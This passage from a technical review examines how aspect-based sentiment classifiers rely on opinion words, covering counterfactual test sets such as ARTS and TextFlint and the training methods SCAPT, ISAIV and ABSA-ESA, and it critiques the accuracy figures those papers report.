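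These studies used other texts, so their results don't show how large the human gap would be on restaurant and laptop reviews. Measuring it would take a few people labeling a few hundred examples. They should work independently and get the same input as the model, one sentence and one aspect. Their accuracy against the official labels would show how far a careful reader falls short on each subset, and their agreement with each other would help separate bad labels from unclear sentences. If they agree on "negative" for the missing disk, the official label is probably wrong, but an example that divides them evenly is of little use for judging any model.

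### Is an opinion word a shortcut?

Even if researchers ruled out every other cause, they would disagree about what to call the remaining fault, because opinion words do express sentiment and a classifier needs to use them.

Wang and colleagues' 2022 paper on ISAIV calls opinion words "confounders". In causal analysis, a confounder is a common cause of two things that makes the link between them misleading. The paper argues that a writer's choice of words affects both the form of the sentence and the sentiment it expresses, so a model may learn the link between word and label instead of working out what the sentence means. It describes four ways this can go wrong:

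- An opinion word may belong to another aspect, as when "definitely good" describes the food and the classifier is asked about the price.
- It may belong to a clause that the writer goes on to reverse. One reviewer was "a little concerned" about a touch pad but found it fine to use, and BERT-SPC answered "negative".
- It may occur in a rhetorical question. BERT-SPC labelled the service positive in "How can hope to stay in business with service like this?", which Wang and colleagues blame on "hope".
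- A word with no fixed polarity may have occurred mostly with one label in training, as "melted" did.

Under the opposing view, a word is a shortcut only if it has no bearing on the correct label. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, call words like "good" and "terrible" genuine, because they causally affect the label, and words like "Spielberg" spurious. To find spurious words, they take the words a BERT classifier gives the most attention, keep those that matter much more in one dataset than in another, and replace each with close synonyms. If accuracy changes a lot, the word is probably spurious. In one kitchen review, replacing "bread" with "loaf" changed the prediction from negative to positive.

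"Good" should pass all of these checks, because it is useful in reviews of films, restaurants and kitchen equipment, and replacing it with a close synonym should seldom change the prediction. But a classifier could still use a "good" that describes the food to judge the price. A method designed to find words like "Spielberg" will therefore miss the fault that the explicit-implicit gap is supposed to reveal.

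Much of the dispute disappears if "shortcut" means a rule rather than a word, as it does for Geirhos and colleagues. The rule "give the aspect the polarity of any opinion word in the sentence" works on most reviews but fails on the price, while "good" remains real evidence about the food. "Confounder" is a less suitable name because it implies an outside influence that makes the sentence and its label appear related, whereas in "the food was good" the word is how the writer conveys the judgement.

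The 2022 paper's results support letting the model use opinion words, and Wang, Zhou and colleagues warn against ignoring them entirely. ISAIV has a setting that controls how strongly training discourages the model from depending on these words. Performance was best at moderate values, 0.4 on laptops and 0.3 on CLIPEval, and fell when the setting was much lower or higher.

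## Testing reliance by altering the text

The explicit-implicit gap can have several causes, because the two subsets differ in more than their opinion words. Editing a sentence avoids most of this problem. If a researcher changes only the word "good" to "bad" in a review, the topic, length and author stay the same, so only the edited word can explain a change in the prediction. The researcher also knows beforehand whether the correct label should change.

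### Four ways a word misleads

The table pairs each of the four misleading cases that Wang and colleagues describe with an edit that would test for it.

| How the word misleads | Original | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| It describes another aspect | The food was "definitely good", but the reviewer can't justify the price | Call the food bad |
| It belongs to a clause that the writer goes on to reverse | The reviewer was "a little concerned" about the touch pad but found it fine | Delete the concern |
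| It occurs in a rhetorical question or a sarcastic remark | "How can hope to stay in business with service like this?" | "Service like this will put them out of business" |
| It is neutral but acquired a polarity in training | "The steak melted in my mouth" | Replace "melted" with "dissolved" |

None of these edits should change the correct label, which is negative for the price and the service and positive for the touch pad and the steak. BERT-SPC mislabelled all four originals, so if it labels an edited version correctly, the word probably caused the original error.

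Editing the text can also test a doubtful explanation for a classifier's error. One reviewer gave up on a laptop's "fancy finger swipes" and attached a mouse. BERT-SPC labelled the sentiment toward the mouse negative instead of neutral, and Wang and colleagues attribute the error to "fancy". But "fancy" is usually praise, and "gave up" is at least as plausible a cause. Replacing each in turn would show which one the classifier used.

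"Melted" probably acquired its negative polarity by accident. Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023) deliberately created a similar association in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*. They trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on Amazon reviews selected so that every review containing "book" was positive and every one containing "movie" was negative. Before this training, the words that RoBERTa represented most similarly to "movie" included "film" and "music". Afterwards they included "flawed" and "disappointing", so the model was representing a neutral word much as it represents criticism.

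### Three edits to the SemEval reviews

The ordinary SemEval test sets seldom show whether a classifier used the right opinion word, because most of their sentences express the same sentiment toward every aspect they mention. In *Tasty Burgers, Soggy Fries*, Xing, Jin and colleagues (2020) found that the target, the aspect the classifier must judge, had the same polarity as every other aspect in its sentence in 79.6% of the restaurant examples and 83.9% of the laptop examples. They designed three edits to separate the target from the other aspects and called the resulting test set ARTS.

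The table applies the three edits to their example sentence, with the burgers as the target. The last two rows show what a human editor might write and what remains when the opinion word is hidden.

| Edit | Sentence | Correct label for the burgers |
|---|---|---|
| None | "Tasty burgers, and crispy fries" | Positive |
| Reverse the target (RevTgt) | "Terrible burgers, but crispy fries" | Negative |
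| Reverse the other aspects (RevNon) | "Tasty burgers, but soggy fries" | Positive |
| Add aspects of the opposite polarity (AddDiff) | "Tasty burgers, crispy fries, but poorest service ever!" | Positive |
| Minimal edit by a person | "Supposedly tasty burgers, and crispy fries" | Negative |
| Hide the opinion word | "____ burgers, and crispy fries" | Unknown |

RevNon and AddDiff test the suspected shortcut directly, because a classifier that relies on any opinion word in the sentence should have trouble with them. A classifier that relies only on the burgers' own opinion word should pass both, as well as RevTgt, which mainly tests whether the classifier responds to the target's opinion word at all.

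A program makes the edits. It looks up antonyms for the opinion words that Fan and colleagues marked, using WordNet, a database of English word meanings. If it finds no suitable antonym, it adds "not". It also changes "and" to "but" where the polarities now differ. If another aspect already contrasts with the target, RevNon strengthens the contrast, so "poor" service becomes "extremely poor". AddDiff appends one to three phrases from elsewhere in the reviews, such as "tables are uncomfortably close".

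Automatic editing makes mistakes. The program changed a laptop's weight from "light" to "dark", and its edit "The menu does not change seasonally" isn't clearly a complaint. Two native speakers therefore checked the sentences. They accepted about 92% as fluent and 94–95% as having the intended polarity, and corrected the rest.

### Scores on the altered reviews

Xing and colleagues count an example as correct only if the classifier correctly labels both the original and every altered version. Under this rule, the attention network ATAE-LSTM's score on restaurant reviews fell from 75.98% to 14.64%, and BERT's fell from 83.04% to 54.82%.

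The two figures in each pair measure different things, because the second requires up to four correct answers for one success. The scores for the separate edits show that, counting each sentence individually, BERT labelled 77% of the 3,530 original and altered restaurant sentences correctly and ATAE-LSTM 55%.

The next table gives the accuracy before and after each edit on the restaurant examples it applies to. RevTgt applies to 846 examples, RevNon to 444 and AddDiff to 1,120.

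| Model | RevTgt | RevNon | AddDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATAE-LSTM | 82.98 → 28.96 | 86.26 → 61.26 | 75.98 → 52.32 |
| BERT | 90.07 → 63.00 | 91.44 → 83.33 | 83.04 → 79.20 |
| BERT without the aspect | 89.60 → 44.80 | 89.86 → 57.21 | 80.62 → 30.89 |

BERT's accuracy fell 27 points when the target's polarity changed, but only eight when the other aspects' polarity changed (RevNon) and four when the program added new aspects (AddDiff). The largest drop thus came from the edit that tests the shortcut least directly. The effects of misleading words do add up, though. Combining RevNon and AddDiff in the same sentence reduced BERT's accuracy from 91.44% to 76.58%.

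RevTgt also changes the mix of labels. About 78% of the explicit restaurant examples are positive, but only about 16% are after reversal. A program that ignored the text and always answered "positive" would drop from 78% to 16% accuracy. ATAE-LSTM's score of 28.96% may partly reflect a similar bias toward the most common label.

RevNon has the opposite weakness because it leaves the correct label unchanged. The label counts for ARTS imply that about 82% of its restaurant examples are positive, so a program that always answers "positive" would score about 82% before and after the edit, close to BERT's 83.33%. Xing and colleagues' strict rule prevents this, because the same answer can't be right for both "tasty burgers" and "terrible burgers".

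BERT given the sentence without the aspect classified only 27 fewer of the 1,120 original restaurant examples correctly than ordinary BERT did. Under the strict rule, it scored 10.89%. A classifier can therefore do nearly as well on the original test set without distinguishing one aspect from another.

Researchers can get a similar contrast from unedited text by choosing sentences whose aspects have different polarities. Every sentence in MAMS, a collection of restaurant reviews, has at least two aspects with different polarities. After training on MAMS, BERT scored 84.51% on the MAMS test set with the aspect included in the input and 49.25% without it.

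### A conflicting result for BERT

Gui, Wang and colleagues (2021) included the same three edits in *TextFlint*, a toolkit of 80 text edits for 12 language tasks. They tested ten classifiers on 847 restaurant examples with obvious opinion words, 582 of which were suitable for RevNon.

On RevTgt, Gui and colleagues report 62.59% for a BERT classifier that receives the aspect, close to the 63.00% reported by Xing and colleagues. The RevNon results are very different. Gui and colleagues' BERT fell from 91.41% to 57.04%, a loss of 34 points, compared with eight for Xing and colleagues.

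Harder sentences probably don't explain the difference between the two BERT losses, because ATAE-LSTM scored almost the same after RevNon in both studies (60.74% and 61.26%). The two BERT classifiers may have been trained differently, and running both on both sets of sentences would show whether they were. Until then, neither loss alone can be taken as the measure of how much BERT relies on opinion words about other aspects.

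Wang and colleagues also report 57.04% for BERT-SPC on TextFlint's RevNon sentences, with the same macro-F1 of 44.43. They probably copied the figures, so the match isn't independent confirmation.

### Minimal edits by people

People can alter a text in ways that an antonym list can't. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowdworkers to reverse the verdicts of film reviews. Each revised review had to be coherent and contain no unnecessary changes. Some workers changed a rating from 3 stars to 8. Others put quotation marks around "deep" and "realistic" to signal doubt, or wrote that a setting was "supposed to be fantastic".

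Each of the 488 test reviews then had a twin with the opposite label. Kaushik and colleagues trained several classifiers on 1,707 unedited reviews and tested them on both versions:

| Classifier | Original reviews | Edited reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine using word frequencies | 80.0 | 51.0 |
| Bi-LSTM, a neural network without BERT's pre-training | 79.3 | 55.7 |
| BERT | 87.4 | 82.2 |

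Random guessing would score 50%. These losses suggest almost the opposite of reliance on opinion words. The words that workers most often removed from negative reviews included "bad" and "worst", and those they most often inserted included "great" and "best". A classifier that relied on opinion words would have labelled many of the edited reviews correctly. The support vector machine also gave weight to words such as "horror" and "romantic", which the workers had no reason to change and which still favoured the old label.

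Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, give the example of a book review that reads "This was a free book that sounded boring to me". Their classifier had learned to treat "free" as negative because it often occurred in negative reviews. When an editor changes "boring" to "interesting", "free" still counts towards a negative label. The classifier's accuracy dropped by 10% to 37% on human-edited texts.

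Minimal edits of whole reviews are good at exposing spurious cues like "free" and "Spielberg". RevNon is better at exposing the misuse of a genuine but insufficient cue, such as a "good" that describes something other than the target aspect.

The choice of editor also affects the test. Kaushik and colleagues gave each review to two workers and compared which positions they changed. The two sets of changes overlapped by 25.5% on average, and the overlap fell from 41.6% for the shortest reviews to 16.2% for the longest. A classifier could pass one worker's version and fail the other's, so a test with several edits of each review would be more reliable.

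In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) criticise minimal edits as simplistic and use a language model to write looser, more varied versions. These may make better training data, but they are weaker diagnostic tests because when a rewrite changes many words at once, we can't tell which of them affected the prediction.

### Hiding the opinion word

A researcher can also delete the opinion word or replace it with a blank, then measure how much the probability of the original label falls. Hiding "tasty" should greatly reduce a classifier's confidence that the burgers are good, while hiding "crispy", which describes the fries, should hardly affect it. If hiding "crispy" has the larger effect, the classifier is relying on a word about the fries to judge the burgers.

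This test only requires marking the opinion words, but its results are harder to interpret than those of a swap. The sentence with the blank has no correct label, so the researcher can't calculate accuracy. "Neutral" would be a reasonable answer, but so would a guess that burgers served with good fries are also good. BERT was trained to fill in hidden words, so it may infer a likely adjective from the rest of the sentence. Its confidence could then stay high even if it normally depends on the opinion word.

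In a related experiment, Kaushik and colleagues took the training reviews, deleted the passages that workers had edited, trained new classifiers on what remained, and tested them on intact reviews. The support vector machine reached 57.8% and the Bi-LSTM 60.2%, so the remaining text still contained weak clues to the label even though it was compatible with either verdict. BERT scored 49.2%, about the same as guessing. This experiment shows what a classifier can learn without the decisive words. Measuring how much an already trained classifier depends on them would require hiding them in the test data.

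### Collecting errors from ordinary text

Editing the text tests a cue that the researcher already suspects. In *Sentiment analysis is not solved!*, Barnes, Øvrelid and Velldal (2019) looked for weaknesses that nobody had thought to test. They trained four kinds of classifier, including BERT, on six English datasets and collected the test sentences that all four misclassified.

Barnes and colleagues judged that 277 of these 1,113 sentences, a quarter, had the wrong label in the original dataset. Errors shared by several models are therefore a good place to look for annotation mistakes. The remaining 836 sentences form a published test set.

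They also tagged the features of each sentence. Mixed polarity occurred in 185 and sarcasm or irony in 58, which correspond roughly to two of Wang and colleagues' four cases. Another 144 mentioned something desirable without praising it, as in "It had a pool", and 81 required world knowledge, such as knowing that a hotel two minutes from the beach is well placed and one two hours away is not. These last two tags cover much of what other researchers call implicit sentiment, but together they account for at most about a fifth of the errors.

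The counts don't show that these features caused the errors, because the features may be just as common in sentences the classifiers got right. Barnes and colleagues made that comparison for negation. In 80% of the correctly classified sentences with a negation, the negation didn't apply to the words expressing sentiment, compared with 25% of the misclassified sentences. They conclude that classifiers learn to ignore most negations. Adding or removing "not" in otherwise identical sentences would test this more directly.

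### Planting a shortcut in the training data

Researchers have to guess which cues a classifier learned from ordinary training data. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) added their own cues to the training data, then tested each classifier on one set of texts where the cue still matched the label and another where they had reversed the relationship.

Their cues belong to three groups:

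- Occurrence cues are particular words or kinds of word. In one experiment, "honestly" appeared more often the higher a Yelp review's rating was. BERT's accuracy was 63.4% when this pattern held and 36.4% when it was reversed.
- Style cues depend on how a text is written. When formal language went with high ratings and casual language with low ones, BERT's accuracy fell from 60.8% to 41.5% on reversal.
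- Concept cues are comments on another subject. Zhou and colleagues joined reviews of a beer's palate (how it feels in the mouth) to reviews of its aroma with the same rating. BERT had to rate the palate, and its accuracy fell from 91.2% to 69.5% when the aroma ratings no longer matched.

The beer experiment most closely resembles the review in which "definitely good" describes the food and the classifier must judge the price. It shows that BERT will use opinions about one aspect to judge another if the two always agree in the training data. Fine-tuned Llama models also did worse on the mismatched reviews.

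The 21.7-point loss probably exaggerates the harm in practice. The planted cue raises the first score, where it is reliable, and lowers the second, where it misleads, so the difference includes both effects. Aroma and palate also agreed perfectly in that training set. The agreement is weaker in real reviews, though still strong if the training data resemble the SemEval test sets, where about four in five examples have no other aspect of a different polarity in the same sentence.

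### Sentences that never had an opinion word

RevTgt and RevNon work only on examples that contain an opinion word about the target. RevTgt applies to 846 restaurant and 466 laptop examples, almost the same numbers as Li and colleagues' explicit subsets (853 and 464). Xing and colleagues mention "a 2-hour wait" as a complaint that is too difficult for their program to reverse. A classifier could therefore pass every RevTgt and RevNon example without being able to infer implied judgements.

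AddDiff works on any sentence, and Xing and colleagues also applied it to the other 274 restaurant examples. They didn't score these examples separately, although these are the most informative for this question. In "Try the tandoori salmon, but service is severely slow", the only clear opinion word describes the service. If a classifier labels the salmon positive in the original sentence but negative in this one, it has used the opinion word for the wrong aspect.

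Researchers could extend RevNon to the 92 restaurant aspects that have no opinion word but share a sentence with an aspect that has one. Reversing that word should not change the implicit aspect's label, unless the writer's judgement of one aspect depends on the other.

These tests show whether a stray opinion word misleads the classifier, but not whether it can infer a judgement from facts. Testing that requires an editor to change the facts. "A 2-hour wait" can become "a 2-minute wait", and a battery life of "probably an hour" can become "probably ten hours". Neither version contains an opinion word, but the correct label changes from negative to positive. A classifier that answers "neutral" whenever it finds no opinion word would get both wrong.

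Several people should independently label the original and altered text before the test. Changing a sentence so that the waiter pours water into the customer's glass instead of onto the customer's hand removes the complaint, but readers may disagree about whether the new sentence is positive.

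## Training classifiers to rely less on opinion words

A training method can raise a classifier's accuracy on the implicit subset without making it depend less on opinion words. For instance, the method may teach the classifier more facts about restaurants or make it better at recognising plain mentions. Researchers therefore also need to check the classifier on altered text. Among methods designed for implicit sentiment, SCAPT adds training data, ISAIV adds a penalty for inconsistent predictions, and ABSA-ESA adds an opinion word to the text.

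### SCAPT: grouping sentences by polarity

Li and colleagues wanted to train BERT on far more implied judgements than the SemEval reviews contain. They collected one-star and five-star reviews from Yelp and Amazon, split them into sentences, and kept those that mention an aspect from the SemEval training data. They labelled each sentence with the polarity of its whole review. A sentence like "The waiter poured water on my hand and walked away" would get a negative label if it came from a one-star review, without any annotator reading it. This produced about two million labelled sentences, three-quarters of them positive.

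These labels take almost no work to produce, but many must be wrong. A five-star review can include a complaint about the parking or a plain list of dishes, and both would be labeled positive. The data also have no neutral class.

SCAPT's main training objective is a contrastive loss, which draws sentences of the same polarity together and pushes the others away. The model represents each sentence *i* as a vector *sᵢ*. For every batch of sentences, the training program calculates:

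P(*i*, *c*) = exp(*sᵢ* · *s_c* / τ) / Σ exp(*sᵢ* · *s_b* / τ), summing over every other sentence *b* in the batch

loss(*i*) = −log[(1/*Cᵢ*) × Σ P(*i*, *c*)], summing over the *Cᵢ* other sentences *c* with the same polarity as *i*

The dot product *sᵢ* · *s_c* measures how similar sentences *i* and *c* are. Li and colleagues set τ to 0.07, which magnifies small differences in similarity. P(*i*, *c*) is sentence *c*'s share of the total similarity.

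Suppose a batch contains the waiter sentence, one other complaint ("The service is dreadful") and two compliments. If the exponential is 4 for the other complaint and 2 for each compliment, the complaint's share is 4/8 and the loss is 0.69. If training changes these values to 18, 1 and 1, the share rises to 0.9 and the loss falls to 0.11. The waiter sentence is now close to an explicit complaint, so a classifier can treat the two alike.

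But the loss depends only on the total share, so a sentence doesn't have to be close to every other sentence of its polarity. In a larger batch, the waiter sentence could reach a low loss by being close to other stories about waiters, even if it is far from "dreadful". Li and colleagues show a two-dimensional plot in which explicit and implicit sentences form tight clusters by polarity, but such plots don't reliably preserve distances.

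Two further objectives preserve information that training on polarity alone would discard. In one, the model learns to restore hidden aspect words, and in the other, it learns to rebuild the whole sentence from its vector. Li and colleagues weight all three objectives equally, then train the model on the SemEval reviews in the usual way.

They also trained a version on the same sentences with an ordinary classification loss (cross-entropy) instead of the contrastive one. This separates the effect of the data from that of the loss. The table converts their accuracies into numbers of correct answers.

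| Version of BERTAsp | Restaurant, explicit (of 853) | Restaurant, implicit (of 267) | Laptop, explicit (of 464) | Laptop, implicit (of 174) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra sentences | 791 | 170 | 382 | 119 |
| Extra sentences, cross-entropy | 799 | 181 | 389 | 132 |
| Extra sentences, SCAPT | 805 | 193 | 393 | 135 |

On the implicit restaurant examples, the data and the contrastive loss each contribute about half of the gain. On the laptop examples, the data account for 13 of the 16 extra correct answers. A laptop manufacturer with plenty of rated reviews could probably get most of the benefit from ordinary training.

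Li and colleagues conclude that SCAPT mainly teaches models to perceive implicit sentiment, because accuracy rises by 8.61 points on the implicit restaurant examples and by less than 2 on the explicit ones. But BERTAsp already got nearly 93% of the explicit examples right, which left little room for improvement. SCAPT removes about the same share of errors in both subsets, 23% of the explicit ones and 24% of the implicit ones. The laptop results fit their conclusion better, since SCAPT removes 13% of the explicit errors and 29% of the implicit ones.

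In a second experiment, Li and colleagues applied SCAPT to a small network that had none of BERT's general training in English. Its accuracy on implicit examples rose from 48.96% to 68.55% for restaurants and from 43.20% to 72.82% for laptops, higher than that of BERTAsp trained without the extra sentences. BERTAsp remained better on explicit examples. For implicit sentiment, training on a million sentences about the relevant products seems to help more than general training in English.

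The gain from contrastive pre-training comes from several parts of the method, not only the contrastive loss. BERTAsp alone scores 85.80% on all the restaurant examples. Pre-training on the extra text without its polarity labels gives 86.73%, adding the labels through cross-entropy gives 87.50%, and the full method gives 89.11%. Dropping the contrastive loss from the full method lowers accuracy by 2.38 points, and keeping it but dropping the other two objectives lowers accuracy by 1.97 points. Li and colleagues report only overall accuracy for these variants, so it is unclear which objective helps with implicit sentiment.

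SCAPT also appears to do very well on altered text. Its accuracy falls from 89.11% on the original restaurant reviews to 80.06% on altered ones, and from 82.76% to 76.13% on laptop reviews. In the same table, BERT's accuracy on restaurant reviews falls from 83.04% to 54.82%.

BERT's 54.82% and SCAPT's 80.06% probably measure different things. BERT's figure is Xing and colleagues' strict score, which counts an example only if the classifier labels every version of it correctly. No whole number of correct answers out of 1,120 examples gives 80.06%, but 2,826 out of the 3,530 original and altered sentences does. No whole number out of the 638 laptop examples gives SCAPT's laptop score either. If Li and colleagues counted each sentence separately, the comparable figure for BERT is about 77%, and SCAPT's lead shrinks from 25 points to three, which is smaller than its six-point lead on the original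 reviews. Averaging over several training runs could also explain SCAPT's scores, so someone should rescore the model with the published code before anyone cites it as a fix for the shortcut.

### ISAIV: penalising inconsistent predictions

Wang and colleagues tried to remove the influence of opinion words without collecting more reviews. Their method, ISAIV, which Ouyang and colleagues list as CLEAN, uses an instrumental variable, a tool from economics.

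Suppose we want to know whether tutoring improves exam marks. Comparing pupils with and without tutors would mislead us, because keen pupils may both hire tutors and study harder. Now suppose a school hands out free tutoring by lottery, and winning affects exam marks only by changing how much tutoring a pupil gets. If winners take four more hours of tutoring on average than losers and score two more marks, each hour adds 2/4, or half a mark. The lottery is the instrument, and keenness is the confounder, which we don't need to measure.

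ISAIV treats the sentence as the cause, its sentiment as the outcome, and opinion words as the confounder. Its instrument is a random edit that swaps, deletes, inserts or replaces words. Wang and colleagues argue that such an edit meets both requirements for an instrument because it changes the sentence and can affect the sentiment only through that change.

Training has two stages. The first finds a number αᵢ for each kind of edit, such that the model's representation of an edited sentence is roughly αᵢ times its representation of the original. The second adds a penalty to the usual classification loss:

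penalty = Σ ‖αⱼ*yᵢ* − αᵢ*yⱼ*‖, summing over pairs of edits *i* and *j*

total loss = classification loss + β × penalty

Here *yᵢ* is the classifier's prediction for the copy made with edit *i*. The reasoning behind the penalty is that each prediction combines a part that comes from the sentence's meaning, *E*, and a bias from opinion words, *B*:

*yᵢ* = αᵢ*E* + *B*

αⱼ*yᵢ* − αᵢ*yⱼ* = (αⱼ − αᵢ)*B*

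Suppose the meaning term *E* is 2 and the bias *B* is 1. With α values of 1 and 0.8, the predictions, α*E* + *B*, are 3 and 2.6. The penalty is |0.8 × 3 − 1 × 2.6| = 0.2, which is the bias multiplied by the difference between the α values. The meaning term cancels out, so reducing the penalty should reduce the bias.

The derivation fails when the α values are equal. The right-hand side is then zero regardless of the bias, so the penalty doesn't measure it. Only α‖*yᵢ* − *yⱼ*‖ remains, a plain consistency loss that discourages the classifier from giving different answers for different copies of a sentence. Small edits should leave a sentence's representation nearly unchanged and give α values close to 1, but Wang and colleagues report no values for α.

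The lottery comparison has two other weaknesses. The school can observe the winners' new marks, but nobody relabels an edited sentence, so ISAIV compares the classifier's own predictions instead of measured outcomes. The derivation also assumes that the bias is the same in every copy of a sentence, but a random deletion can remove an opinion word such as "good" from one copy and leave it in another.

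Consistency training is a simpler explanation for the possible benefit. In the review where "definitely good" describes the food, one copy may lose "good" while another keeps it. Training the classifier to give the same answer for the price in both copies encourages it to ignore the word.

The same penalty applies when the aspect is the food, even though "good" then determines the label. Deleting "not" from "not good" reverses the judgement, as does swapping "great" and "dreadful" in "Great food but the service is dreadful", yet the penalty rewards a classifier for leaving its prediction unchanged. A moderate β limits this damage because the classification loss still rewards correct use of opinion words.

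ISAIV improves accuracy on implicit examples. On restaurants, it gets 186 of the 267 implicit examples right (69.66%), compared with 171 for Wang and colleagues' own BERT-SPC. On laptops, it gets 137 of 175 right (78.29%), compared with 122. On explicit examples, it gets only seven more right for restaurants and one more for laptops.

Adding the edited copies as ordinary training examples never improved BERT-SPC's implicit accuracy in either domain, so this gain must come from the penalty rather than the extra text. An experiment with every α fixed at 1, which would reduce the penalty to a plain consistency loss, is still needed to test whether the instrumental variable adds anything.

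ISAIV's gain depends on the number of copies per sentence. The published results use the best setting for each dataset, which is eight copies for restaurants and four for laptops. With 16 copies, implicit accuracy on restaurants is only 65.54%, four more correct answers than BERT-SPC. Wang and colleagues list only training and test examples for each dataset, so they may have chosen these settings by their test scores, which would make the reported accuracies slightly too high.

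Their comparison also omits SCAPT's best model, BERTAsp with SCAPT, which scores 72.28% on implicit restaurant examples and beats ISAIV. It does include the small network with SCAPT (68.55%), which ISAIV beats. The difference in training data doesn't justify the omission, since both SCAPT models used the same extra sentences.

Wang and colleagues tested ISAIV on only one kind of altered text, RevNon, which reverses the opinions about aspects other than the one being classified. The food and price review has the same kind of conflict, so ISAIV should do well on RevNon. On restaurants, ISAIV scores 58.77% and BERT-SPC scores 57.04%, a difference of about ten examples out of 582. The BERT classifiers in two earlier studies differed by 26 points on versions of this edit, so a lead of 1.73 points is very weak evidence that the penalty reduces reliance on opinion words about other aspects.

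Accuracy on the laptop data rises from 51.05% to 59.45%, but macro-F1 rises only from 41.01 to 43.24, which suggests that many of the extra correct answers belong to the most common label.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DINER*, also use causal methods but reject an instrumental variable because it would complicate their causal diagram. They point out that more than half of the aspects in the SemEval data occur with only one polarity, which gives classifiers another shortcut. A classifier can learn that "menu" is usually neutral and label it correctly without using opinion words or inferring the sentiment, which would raise its accuracy on implicit-sentiment examples.

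DINER trains one part of the model on the aspect alone and subtracts its contribution from the final prediction. For the review text, it uses backdoor adjustment:

P(label | do(review)) = Σ P(label | review, *c*) × P(*c*), summing over contexts *c*

DINER, by Wu and colleagues, estimates the label in each kind of context, such as a review that praises other dishes, and averages the estimates, weighting each by how common its context is. Wu and colleagues built it for Xing and colleagues' altered reviews rather than for the implicit subset.

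### ABSA-ESA: adding an opinion word

Ouyang and colleagues take nearly the opposite approach to ISAIV. Their method, ABSA-ESA, generates a sentence with an opinion word, adds it to the review, and classifies the combined text. In one review, a diner who tried to book a table complains that "both times, the hostess didn't have my name". When ABSA-ESA adds "Hostess service was awful", the prediction changes from neutral to negative.

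Ouyang and colleagues generate sentences with T5, a language model that takes in text and produces text. They pair each training sentence with a target sentence from the explicit subset that has the same polarity and the same or a similar aspect, then train T5 to produce the target from the original.

A target sentence may also contain an opinion about something else, as in "Bad service while the food here in our dinner is worthy of being recommended". Two changes to the training loss are meant to stop T5 from attaching "bad" to the food. The first gives each word a weight that depends on its grammatical distance from the aspect:

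weight = 1 − softmax(distance)

For three words at distances 1, 2 and 5, the weights are 0.98, 0.95 and 0.06, so the formula mostly mutes the farthest word. The second change takes the four words nearest the same aspect in a sentence of a different polarity and treats them as unwanted:

loss = −log[*p*(target word) / (*p*(target word) + Σ *p*(unwanted words))]

T5 writes the new sentence using a search procedure that keeps six partial sentences at a time and continues until a finished sentence contains the aspect or a similar term.

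ABSA-ESA reaches 70.78% accuracy on the implicit restaurant examples and 80.00% on the laptop ones, compared with 65.92% and 72.60% for T5 without added sentences, a gain of about 13 correct answers in each domain. Accuracy on explicit examples hardly changes, rising from 93.08% to 93.77% on restaurants and from 83.17% to 83.35% on laptops.

Removing the search procedure lowers accuracy on the implicit restaurant examples to 67.81%, and removing the distance weights lowers it to 68.16%. Removing the unwanted-word loss lowers it by only 1.5 points. These differences amount to four to eight examples, too few to rank the three components with confidence.

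Ouyang and colleagues say their implicit accuracy is the best in the comparison, but they note in a footnote that they used the version of BERTAsp without external training data. SCAPT's implicit accuracy is higher than ABSA-ESA's on restaurants, at 72.28%, but lower on laptops, at 77.59%. Ouyang and colleagues also argue that the added sentences make predictions more decisive, citing average entropies between 2.40 and 2.63. Entropy over three labels can't exceed log 3, which is 1.10 with natural logarithms and 1.58 with base 2, so these figures can't be the entropy defined by the paper's formula.

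The examples suggest that the classifier still relies on opinion words. In three of the four published cases, it labels the original review "neutral" and finds the right polarity only after T5 adds "awful", "nice and attentive" or "love". Fei and colleagues observed the same behaviour with the tandoori salmon. The generator infers bad service from the missing reservation, and the classifier then labels the generator's output.

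For a company that only wants correct labels, this may not matter. T5 isn't given the right polarity for a new review, so the system as a whole has to infer it. But if T5 gets a review's polarity wrong, the classifier will probably repeat the mistake. The fourth example shows how easily that could happen. T5 added "I have not seen a problem with the service" to the neutral remark "Going to bring it to service today". Ouyang and colleagues say the added sentence contains no opinion word, though many readers would take it as mild praise.

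ABSA-ESA, which adds a sentence with explicit opinion words to a review, was not tested on altered text. For a diner's review about a lost reservation, a simple check would be to replace "awful" with "excellent" in the added sentence and leave the diner's own words unchanged. If the prediction becomes positive, the classifier is ignoring the lost reservation.

### Comparing the three methods

The next table shows implicit accuracy and the explicit-implicit gap before and after each method's special training. Each starting model comes from the same paper as the method.

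| Method | Starting model | Restaurant, implicit | Restaurant gap | Laptop, implicit | Laptop gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAPT | BERTAsp | 63.67 → 72.28 | 29.1 → 22.1 | 68.39 → 77.59 | 13.9 → 7.1 |
| ISAIV | BERT-SPC | 64.04 → 69.66 | 27.6 → 22.8 | 69.71 → 78.29 | 11.3 → 2.9 |
| ABSA-ESA | T5 | 65.92 → 70.78 | 27.2 → 23.0 | 72.60 → 80.00 | 10.6 → 3.4 |

The final scores of the best and worst of the three methods differ by only seven correct answers on restaurants and about five on laptops, well within the margin of error. All three leave a gap of 22 to 23 points between explicit and implicit accuracy on restaurants. ISAIV has the smallest gap on laptops, partly because its explicit accuracy is the lowest, at 81.21% compared with 84.70% for SCAPT.

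It is therefore better to choose among these methods on practical grounds. SCAPT needs a large supply of rated reviews about the same kind of product. In *Multi-Task Learning with LLMs for Implicit Sentiment Analysis*, Lai, Xie and colleagues (2024) criticise the effort needed to prepare such data. ABSA-ESA needs training reviews with annotated opinion words, and ISAIV needs only the labelled reviews and a program that edits them.

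A larger model can be more accurate on implicit examples than models trained with any of these three methods, even if nothing in its training discourages the shortcut. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-7B on the labelled reviews alone, and it reached 75.28% accuracy on the implicit restaurant examples and 81.14% on the laptop ones. However, it labelled the chicken parmigiana in a list of "classics" positive instead of neutral, probably because of the word "classics".

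### Learning from a language model's explanations

More recent methods use a large language model to state the implied opinion in each training example. In Lai and colleagues' method, MT-ISA, GPT-4o-mini infers the aspect (what the reviewer is talking about), the underlying opinion and the polarity. If the polarity is wrong, the model receives feedback and tries again. Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, then learns to produce all three.

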